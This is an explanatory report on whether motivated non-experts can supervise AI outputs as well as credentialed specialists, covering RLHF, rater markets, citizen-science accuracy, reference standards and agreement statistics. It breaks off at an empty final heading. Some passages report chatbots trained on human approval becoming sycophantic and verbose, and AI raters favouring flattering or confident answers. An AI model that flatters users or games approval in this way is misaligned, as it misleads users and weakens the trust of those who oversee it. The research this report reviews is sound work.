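# Can Engaged Non-Experts Supervise AI as Well as Credentialed Specialists?

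## What supervising an AI system involves and who does it

People supervise an AI system by comparing, grading and correcting its outputs. Developers use these judgments to train the system and measure its performance. The people who make them are called raters, or in job adverts also annotators, labelers or AI tutors. Some are specialists, who hold a professional qualification in the subject they judge or have long practised it for pay, such as a pharmacist who grades answers about drug doses. Others are engaged non-experts, who lack the qualification but are motivated, practised at rating, or both. Since 2025 AI companies have shifted spending towards specialists. Whether they need specialists, and for which judgments, depends on what the ratings are for and how one measures them.

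### How a judgment reaches the model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. This makes it fluent, but it also leads it to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including harmful passages. The main technique for steering it afterwards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer merges their answers, for example by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the merged rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. Fourth, further training shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

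The usual reward model gives each output a score and predicts that a rater will prefer output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A; if A scores two points higher, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether an output is true, so if raters tend to pick the longer answer, training raises the scores of longer answers.

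The method assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert counts this among the method's core intuitions in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is also the main reason to hope that a non-expert could judge work that only a specialist could produce. Even a pair of wrong answers is useful if one is less wrong and the rater can tell which.

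Ordinary users also do some of this rating, mostly without thinking of it as work, when they press thumbs-up buttons or vote on Arena, a public site that shows visitors two models' answers to the same prompt.

Chatbots trained on such comparisons became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical use, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. No program can do the same for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for grading an output. Physicians, for instance, write rubrics for medical answers. A rubric can be used to test a finished model or to score outputs during training.

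Once a rubric exists, AI raters, which are models that grade a model's outputs, can apply it in place of people, and they now do much of the grading. Coyne cites early studies in which AI rankings trained models about as well as human rankings did, or better, at a much lower price. Lambert points out that nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models. Besides comparing answers, people now spend much of their effort writing prompts and working on tasks at the edge of what models can do, where non-experts would likely struggle most.

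### Who the raters are

Most large AI companies hire raters through intermediaries. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $130 each a day, so for most of them this is a side job or a stopgap. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

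Specialists cost more, though how much more is hard to determine. Recruiters have offered lawyers up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But the median advert offers $50, according to the 5 December 2026 count in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform at $300 an hour and another at $24 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Some of that gap reflects differences in the work across the three professions, but it is wide enough that a buyer should not infer skill from price.

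The clearest switch from generalists to specialists happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). They were about a third of a team of 1,500, and staff had taken tests in particular subjects beforehand, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Managers wrote to those laid off that the company no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. xAI announced that its specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would increase their number tenfold.

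xAI spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, then paused hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June. According to Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*, recruiters could not keep up with the applicants, and insiders did not expect the pause to last. Days later the team still had hundreds of experts, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. The company therefore does not seem to have gone back to generalists, but it had trouble finding and vetting specialists.

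xAI's announcement gave no error rates for either group, so the case is not evidence about accuracy. A firm that wants to sell a chatbot to banks also has reasons to hire bankers whether or not they rate better. The market for generalists still exists. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so a large majority are not experts.

### Credentials, competence and engagement

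These adverts use the word "expert" without distinguishing three properties. A credential is a qualification or a record of paid practice. Measured competence is how often a rater answers test items correctly. The organiser mixes these items, which have known answers, into the work. Engagement is interest in the task and sustained practice at it. The three often occur together, since people who know a subject tend to score well on it and care about it, but a person can have one without the others.

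People are specialists in particular subjects, and raters change subjects from week to week, so a rater can be a specialist on one project and not on the next. One example is Katya, the pseudonymous former journalist whom the feature in 凤凰网 follows. On her first Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for what made the answers ideal. On her second, she graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of these conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. Her writing career gave her some claim to be a specialist in the first job, but it is hard to say what credential would make anyone a specialist in the second.

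Data companies advertise their raters' CVs, probably because a CV takes minutes to check, whereas measuring competence requires test items with known answers. xAI's tests went somewhat further than checking CVs. But knowing a subject is a different skill from spotting a model's mistakes in it, and a good accountant can miss an error that a chatbot states confidently in its tax advice.

Engagement gets the least attention of the three, and the way companies organise the work tends to reduce it. Katya enjoyed her first project, but it stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among US data workers' grievances. Many projects also end before workers have had enough practice. In Lambert's example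 of a typical six-week contract, the first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Some of that waste comes from instructions that are still changing, and some presumably comes from raters who are still learning the task, whatever their degrees.

### What volunteer science can and cannot tell us

The largest body of comparisons between volunteers and professionals comes from citizen science, research in which volunteers collect or classify data. Volunteers for the original Galaxy Zoo sorted about a million images of galaxies by shape, and volunteers for Snapshot Serengeti name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. This work resembles rating in that many people make short judgments under written instructions, several of them usually judge the same item, and their answers can be compared with professionals'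 answers. The volunteers are also engaged in a way that contract raters may not be. Some notice things that nobody asked about, such as the "Green Peas", an unexpected kind of galaxy that turned up in Galaxy Zoo (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science*).

Nearly all of this work is about images. Fortson and colleagues introduce a collection of papers on AI in citizen science. Five concern ecology, four astronomy and one biomedicine, and most involve people or machines finding or identifying objects in images. Some projects use text, such as Lives of Literary Characters, in which "citizen readers" work alongside language models, but they are a small part of the field. The focus on images is a limitation because a photograph of a zebra contains nearly everything a person with a field guide needs to name the animal, while checking a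 paragraph on whether two drugs interact requires information that isn't in the paragraph.

Unlike the animals in wildlife images, a chatbot's answers are shaped by training that rewards human approval. Lambert lists some of the resulting habits, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, writing at length and relying on formatting. The mistakes that survive this training are disproportionately the ones that earlier raters failed to catch. Volunteers' accuracy on images therefore probably overstates how well they would judge a well-written wrong answer. It should be a better guide to tasks where the rater has the evidence at hand, such as checking whether an answer followed an instruction or whether a summary matches its document.

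### What a rater's answer is for

Judging whether a non-expert rates as well as a specialist requires knowing what makes a rating good. Coyne argues that developers seldom state this explicitly, and that they have used raters in three different roles.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, and they may overrule a rater who says otherwise. OpenAI used raters this way for its 2022 model InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A non-expert in this role does as well as a specialist by agreeing with the designers as often. A careful generalist who has studied the instructions could well agree with them more often than a physician with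 firm views.

Raters can also supply evidence, meaning information the designers lack. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. The correct dose does not depend on anyone's opinion, so non-experts supervise "as well as" specialists here if they are right as often. If credentials help anywhere, they should help with this kind of question, and Coyne would give priority to raters with expertise in the domain. But some evidence concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive. A representative sample of the community is the natural source for that evidence, and a panel of specialists may be a worse source.

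The third role is authority, in which a rater's answer counts because of who the rater is. A random, representative group of raters acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Coyne would use it for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public is owed a say in how a chatbot handles the controversy. Asking whether such a panel decides as well as specialists is a bit like asking whether voters vote as well as political scientists. Screening its members for agreement with experts would make the panel unrepresentative and so remove the reason its answers count.

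Paid raters could hold this sort of authority, but there is reason to doubt that they ever do, since the company writes the questions and can end the contract. Coyne points out that organisations do bind themselves to bodies they have created, as governments do with independent agencies. Current practice is far from this. Katya's managers would not even tell her whose model she was training.

Real tasks mix the roles. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to judge harmlessness by company policy, the rater's own standards or the public's. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters so often disagree. They also make it harder to compare non-experts with specialists, because the two groups may differ as a result of answering different questions, and anyone relying on a single accuracy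 score would attribute the difference to skill. Coyne proposes splitting a judgment into its dimensions and choosing, instructing and checking raters separately for each. One group would then judge whether a chatbot's advice on a medicine is correct, and another whether its tone is what the company wants.

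## Setting the standard that raters must meet

Suppose a company wants to know whether engaged non-experts can do as well as pharmacists on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a chatbot's advice on a medicine is correct. It first needs a reference standard, which is the set of answers it will score both groups against. It then needs a measure of how close each group comes to those answers, and a limit on how much worse the non-experts can do and still count as equally good. The reference standard probably matters most, because some standards make it almost impossible for the specialists to score lower than the non-experts.

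### What to score raters against

Anyone can check whether a dose matches the official prescribing information or whether a program passes its tests. Where such a check exists, it is the best standard, because the result does not depend on who is judging. But it can miss other mistakes. If a chatbot gives the right dose but leaves out a warning that the patient needed, a rater whom the company scores only on doses can overlook the omission and still look perfect. Raters can also often look up the answers to checkable questions, and non-experts probably do better on those than on the rest of the job. Even specialists' tests also contain errors, because people write the answer keys.

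Much professional work has no established answer to look up, so the organiser asks several specialists and takes the majority's answer, or has them argue until they agree. This works for almost any question, but the answer key doesn't show how unsure the specialists were, because a vote of three to two produces the same key as a vote of five to nothing. Any mistake that most of them share also enters the key as the correct answer. If the company then scores those same specialists against the key, they are bound to do well, and a non-expert who spots their mistake loses a point.

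The organiser can also wait for later outcomes, such as a biopsy that confirms or refutes a diagnosis, or a court ruling that upholds a contract clause or strikes it down. Outcomes can show that a whole profession was wrong. But they are slow, and the company may have retired the model that wrote the advice before they arrive. They are also noisy, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly. Some outcomes are never seen because people acted on the judgment. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

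Most tests will have to mix these standards. An organiser who uses consensus can at least keep each specialist's vote and report separately how raters did on the items the specialists disagreed on.

### Scoring the specialists too

Specialists have to take the same test as non-experts, whatever the standard. Ecologists have argued about this for years, because they rely on volunteers to record plants and animals and worry about the results. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing data quality in citizen science* that few projects measure how accurate professionals are under the same conditions. Where researchers have checked, professionals also make mistakes. Experts who named the animals in Snapshot Serengeti's photographs were right 96.6% of the time, and most of their errors came from fatigue and slips in data entry. Experts who examined street trees in Massachusetts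 agreed on the species 98% of the time but on the tree's condition only 89% of the time, and professionals disagree about animal counts as well. Rating chatbot answers is more like assessing a tree's condition than naming its species, because it calls for an opinion about quality.

The professionals' own error rate changes how the volunteers look. In one study of target plants that Kosmala and colleagues cite, volunteers correctly identified 82% of the easy species and 65% of the hard ones. Against a perfect score they were 18 points short on the easy species. But the professionals scored 88%, only 6 points more. (There is no separate figure for professionals on easy species, so the real gap there may be larger.)

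Treating professionals as infallible also distorts the measurement of volunteers' accuracy. If a volunteer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a professional answers 88% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 80% of the questions (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12). A researcher who takes the professional's answers as the truth will report that the volunteer is 80% accurate and wrongly conclude that the professional is more accurate.

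Reviews of volunteer data reach different conclusions, partly for this reason. A 2015 systematic review in the journal Conservation Biology found that researchers usually assumed professionals' data to be better. When researchers had compared both groups with the same standard of accuracy, the professionals were more accurate in only four of seven cases. This is encouraging for volunteers, but it is very little evidence. The result is compatible with professionals being more accurate in anywhere from 18% to 90% of all such comparisons. The small number of these comparisons may be the more useful finding. In a later review of volunteer water-quality monitoring, all fifteen studies that compared volunteers with professionals took the professionals' measurements as the standard.

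The largest count is less favourable to volunteers. Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, started from 16 studies in ecology and environmental science and followed citations until they found no new ones, which gave them 63 papers and 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' and professionals' data. Depending on the method the researchers had used, they counted a comparison as acceptable if the two groups agreed at least 80% of the time, if their figures had a correlation of at least 0.5, or if a statistical test found no significant difference. Volunteers met these standards, which the review calls relatively low, in 55% of the comparisons of agreement, 51% of the correlations and 62% of the significance tests. Yet 73% of the papers' abstracts described the volunteers' data favourably.

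Those pass rates could be wrong in either direction. Most of the papers assumed the professionals were right, which is unfair to the volunteers. But percentage agreement includes agreement by chance, and a standard of "no significant difference" is easiest to meet when the study is small. About a fifth of the studies had fewer than ten volunteers.

Kosmala and colleagues are the most optimistic. They write that a growing body of publications "clearly shows" that citizen-science projects can match or surpass professionals. Their paper is a narrative review that picks examples to show what good projects do, and one of its authors led the study behind its Snapshot Serengeti figures. They ask what volunteers *can* achieve with good task design and training, whereas Aceves-Bueno and colleagues count every published comparison they could find, including tasks at which volunteers did badly. The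 two papers' numbers conflict less than their conclusions. Kosmala and colleagues put volunteers' typical accuracy in naming species at 70–95%, and the 80% threshold that Aceves-Bueno and colleagues use falls inside that range, so many results should fall on either side of it. Whether 75% is acceptable depends on what the data are for, so Aceves-Bueno and colleagues advise researchers to decide what is "good enough" before they collect anything.

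### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Chance agreement is a bigger problem in AI ratings than in most ecology, because serious faults in a good model's outputs are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a rater who never flags a fault, perhaps without reading any of the outputs, agrees with the reference standard 98% of the time.

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of answers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rater who never flags anything answers "fine" 100% of the time, and 98% of the standard's answers are "fine", so p_e is 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98. That equals p_o, so kappa is 0. Fleiss's kappa, which Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend reporting alongside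 percentage agreement, extends kappa to more than two raters.

Kappa also has a weakness, which two more raters illustrate. All three raters in the table judge the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty. The sparing rater catches 10 of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10 good ones. The liberal rater catches 18 but wrongly flags 98.

| Rater | Raw agreement | Kappa | Faulty outputs missed | Good outputs wrongly flagged |
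|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 98% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Flags sparingly | 98% | 0.49 | 50% | 1% |
| Flags liberally | 90% | 0.24 | 10% | 10% |

The liberal rater has the lowest raw agreement of the three, and the sparing rater has the highest kappa. But the liberal rater misses only 2 faulty outputs, while the others miss 10 and 20. If someone else reviews whatever a rater flags, the liberal rater may be the best one to hire, though the reviewer would have to check 116 outputs instead of 20.

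Kappa also changes with the mix of items. If half the outputs were faulty and the raters kept the same error rates, the sparing rater's kappa would still be 0.49 but the liberal rater's would rise to 0.80, reversing their ranking. So a kappa from a test full of deliberate faults does not carry over to ordinary work, and kappas from two projects can't be meaningfully compared without knowing how common faults were in each. The two error rates in the right-hand columns don't depend on the mix, at least as long as the faults are equally hard to spot. A company comparing non-experts with specialists should therefore report both error rates for both groups.

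### How far specialists agree about AI output

It is unfair to expect a group of non-experts to agree with specialists more than specialists agree with each other. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of how well models do real professional work, provides the best figures on this. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

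Each grader's verdict counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the distance between their scores, so a tie and a win give an agreement of 0.5. The specialists' agreement with one another averaged 70.8% over all pairs, and their agreement with an automated grader that OpenAI built from its model GPT-5 was 65.7%.

Two raters tossing coins would agree 50% of the time on this measure, so 70.8% is well short of consensus. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less suited to their three ordered scores. Versions of kappa exist for ordered scores, and without one, readers can't tell how much of the 70.8% agreement is due to chance.

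A rough calculation suggests that the automated grader is less accurate than a specialist by more than the 5-point difference between the two figures. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties and that graders make their mistakes independently. Two specialists who agree 70.8% of the time are then each right about 82% of the time (0.822² + 0.178² ≈ 0.71). Even a flawless judge would agree with either of them only 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. The gap in accuracy is therefore about 8 points, which the specialists' own errors reduce to 5. These assumptions are crude, since the graders also weighed style and layout, where there may be no right answer. But random error in the standard generally makes good and bad raters look more alike, which makes it easier to argue that a cheaper group is just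 as good.

All the human graders came from the occupation in question, so the study sets a standard for non-experts but doesn't show how close they would come to meeting it. That standard may also have dropped since. Patwardhan and colleagues found that specialists agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The strongest models in the study date from 2025. If the pattern has held, specialists agree even less about the output of current models, which makes a single specialist's verdict less useful as an answer key.

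### When the model does better than the specialist

On hard diagnostic cases, AI systems now get more answers right than doctors do. The best-known example is MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in Science. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it works through a case in steps, requesting the patient's history, ordering tests, and revising its hypotheses as results come in.

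The test behind it is a good model of how to set a standard. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file answers the questions and reports the test results, making up plausible results for tests that the published case does not mention. The reference standard is the journal's published diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer against it on a five-point scale that physicians wrote, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means that some detail is missing but treatment would stay largely the same.

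Physicians checked this automated judge on 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from doctors. They disagreed with it on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', though with so few disagreements, one more or one fewer would have changed either figure noticeably.

In the published results, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the cases. General physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On a second set of cases, from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The general physicians in the first comparison gained 14 points from looking things up, so a comparison that bars raters from the sources they would normally use will understate their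 ability.

박 also relays TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. That is a fair objection to the size of the gap, but specialists in the right field have lost similar contests. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) reports a test of 22 gastroenterologists on 67 hard cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Using search engines and other traditional resources, the gastroenterologists named 45.5% of the diagnoses that the researchers considered instructive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic replaced long ago, named 76.1%. The advantage also extends beyond puzzles from journals. When researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, it matched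 and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

If Microsoft's researchers had had no published diagnoses and had used a general physician's answers as the key, the system could not have scored above 53%. The physician is right on 36% of the cases, and the system could match the physician on at most those cases plus the 17% that the system gets wrong, if both made the same mistakes. Its score would probably have been far lower, because there are many ways to be wrong about a rare disease. A second physician who shared the first one's habits could score higher than the system while being right half as often. A panel would do better than one physician if its members made different mistakes, but where most of them miss the diagnosis, a majority vote will usually miss it too. A model trained on the panel's answers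 would learn to diagnose like the panel.

So specialist consensus is a poor standard for factual questions on which models outperform specialists, and the organiser needs answers established by other means. Those answers also have limits. The journal picks unusual cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that matching the expected diagnosis in a simulation does not show that patients would fare better.

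Specialists are still useful here for two reasons. First, judging a diagnosis is easier than making one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it as right when a system names it and lays out the evidence, and the 36% figure doesn't measure how often that happens. The physicians who checked the automated judge had an even easier job, because they could compare each answer with the published one. With a good enough answer key, some of that checking might not need a physician. Second, some questions are about what a profession accepts, such as whether a treatment plan meets the usual standard of care. For those questions, the specialists' consensus is the right answer by definition.

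### How close is close enough

Once the company has a standard and a measure, it can compare the two groups. Suppose it decided beforehand to accept non-experts who are up to 3 percentage points less accurate than specialists. Both groups judge the same 400 outputs. Only the non-experts are right on 20, only the specialists are right on 28, and on the rest both groups are right or both are wrong. The difference in accuracy is (20 − 28) / 400, or −2 percentage points.

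That is inside the limit, but another 400 outputs would give a somewhat different result. The standard error of the difference is

√(20 + 28 − (20 − 28)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.0173,

or 1.73 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −5.4 to +1.4 points.

An ordinary significance test on these numbers finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.25), but that does not show that the non-experts are as good as the specialists. Many of the passes that Aceves-Bueno and colleagues counted are nonsignificant results like this one. A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that the non-experts are good enough, which means the whole interval must lie above −3. Here it extends down to −5.4, so the company has not shown that the non-experts are within 3 points of the specialists, or that they are worse.

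Rating more outputs would narrow the interval. At the same rates, the company would need about 4,600 outputs to bring the lower end up to −3, and even then the raters would have only about a 50% chance of meeting the standard. An 80% chance would require about 9,400. A limit of 5 points would reduce the 4,600 to about 510. Because the limit has a large effect on the cost of the test, the company should base it on the consequences of an extra error. It should also write the limit down before seeing any results, since someone who has already seen the −5.4 might choose 6 points so that the raters pass.

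The interval also does not account for chance in which people did the rating, only in which outputs they rated. If five non-experts judged all 400 outputs, another five could do better or worse, so a company that plans to hire hundreds should test many of them.

When faults are rare, a comparison on a random sample depends almost entirely on how the two groups treat good outputs. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a sample of 400 contains only about eight faulty ones. To compare how many faults each group misses, the company has to add faulty outputs on purpose and run a separate test on those, with its own limit.

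Finally, errors in the answer key make the test too easy to pass. If the key is one specialist's verdict, and specialists are right about 82% of the time, as in the rough calculation from GDPval, then a true gap of 3 points will show up as about 2. A company with a key like that should either tighten its limit in proportion or pay for a better key.

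## Dividing judgments between non-experts and specialists

A group's accuracy score averages over very different questions. Suppose a 70-year-old man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen he can take for a sore knee. The chatbot politely gives the maximum daily dose from the packet and correctly converts it to tablets, but doesn't mention that taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Almost anyone can judge the tone, look up the dose and check the arithmetic. But the missing warning could kill him, and a rater who has never heard of the interaction will probably approve the answer. A company can have non-experts check the tone, dose and arithmetic, and pay a pharmacist only to look for dangers like this interaction.

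### Sorting judgments by what it takes to check them

The organiser can start with a few dozen outputs and list the ways each could be wrong. Sorting by fault is better than sorting by subject, because one medical answer can contain both a rude sentence and a dangerous omission. For each fault, the organiser then asks what a rater would need in order to notice it.

| What the rater needs | Possible fault in the ibuprofen answer | Who can check |
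|---|---|---|
| Perception and everyday sense | It is rude, or ignores the question | Non-experts |
| A source that settles the fact | The dose differs from the packet leaflet | Non-experts who have the source |
| Something to run or calculate | The number of tablets is wrong | Non-experts with a suitable tool |
| Background knowledge | It leaves out the bleeding risk | Specialists, or non-experts with a specialist's checklist |

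If a fault could go in two rows, the organiser should choose the lower one, because sending an easy check to a specialist wastes only money. The sorting is guesswork until somebody tests it, so both groups should rate a sample of each kind of fault against the reference standard. If the non-experts fall outside the limit the company set beforehand, specialists should take over checking that kind of fault. If the specialists do no better than the non-experts, the company can stop paying specialists to check it.

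Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a similar system to build training data for reward models. Language models tagged each pair of answers with the type of task, how objective the choice was and how controversial, and wrote a guideline for judging that particular pair. Human raters corrected the tags and followed rules that depended on them. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and to have code run before they called it correct. They could ask AI models for help but could not leave the decision to them. (An organiser could also route items by how confident an AI rater is, but that does not reveal what knowledge a check requires.)

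Non-experts can do well where common sense is enough. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific labelled TikTok material for hate speech. An expert then relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items (kappa = 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Because there was only one expert, it is unclear who was wrong when the expert and the crowd disagreed.

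Common sense doesn't help if raters don't read the text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to judge summaries of long inputs. It screened the workers, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy to spot, but only 24% passed. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for long, partly subjective tasks, but the result probably reflects effort more than ability, and engaged non-experts might have done better.

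Some errors are easier than others to settle by checking a report's sources. *DeepFact* (2026) divides the errors in long AI-written research reports into bad sourcing, faulty analysis and over-generalisation. A non-expert can catch an invented reference by trying to find it, but catching a misread experiment requires understanding the experiment. Over-generalisation falls between the two, since anyone can see that a report has dropped a qualifier from its source, but it may take a specialist to know whether the qualifier mattered.

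### When checking is easier than producing

Some research problems, like sudoku puzzles, are much harder to solve than to check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer program can check. The person running the program does not need to be able to solve the problems or even understand the solutions.

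Checking is easy in these cases because somebody can list in advance everything a correct answer must satisfy and test each item quickly. For a sudoku, the list is its 27 rows, columns and boxes. There is no such list for the man with the sore knee unless somebody who knows pharmacology writes one. To notice the missing warning, the rater has to work out what a good answer would have contained, which is most of the work of writing it. Checking can also be slow because there is so much to read, as when someone has to read forty documents to find out whether a summary of them left out anything important.

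GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, measured how well non-experts can answer specialist questions when they can look things up. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), although they spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later identified.

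Random guessing would score 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the non-experts knew the answer to about 12% of the questions ((34 − 25) / 75) and the specialists to about 53%. The right answer was always among the options, so the task was already close to checking, yet the non-experts still got most of the questions wrong. But the questions were chosen to be hard to answer by searching, so the result applies to the hardest part of a rater's work and provides little evidence about the rest.

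Models have since overtaken both groups. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs new models on it, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Artificial Analysis lists human scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for non-experts beside the Diamond results, but those scores are for the full set. Diamond includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection determines how those same people score on it.

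Specialists are also less reliable outside their own subfield. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 questions from across chemistry, while one of them scored 94.1% within his own domain. Still, on 94% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the correct answer. A company that hires a chemist to check answers about all of chemistry may get much less accurate checks than it expects, and should sort the specialist work by subfield too.

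### Confident wording

A rater who cannot or does not check a claim has to judge it by something else, which may be its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect with models that are now long out of date. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each of 900 outputs contained, and another scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer that trains on overall scores gives accuracy less weight than it probably intends.

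In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models sound either authoritative or unsure. They also checked 300 outputs for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers thought the hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this could be partly because better answers deserve more confidence.

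Hosking and colleagues rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own annotations. They study language models, and the outputs they judged were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They had no obvious qualification for judging such texts that the crowdworkers lacked, but they had more reason to be careful. They also knew what they were looking for, which could have biased their results. If their annotations were still better, the study is evidence for engaged non-experts at least as much as for specialists.

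The crowdworkers also had trouble judging criteria separately. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge factuality separately. A company that has one group judge tone and another judge facts therefore saves money and avoids some of the influence of one judgment on the other.

More recent work has found similar habits in AI raters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI raters for biases that include a preference for confident answers over hedged ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI raters preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Replacing crowdworkers with a model would not remove the problem, and could make it worse.

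### Writing specialist knowledge down

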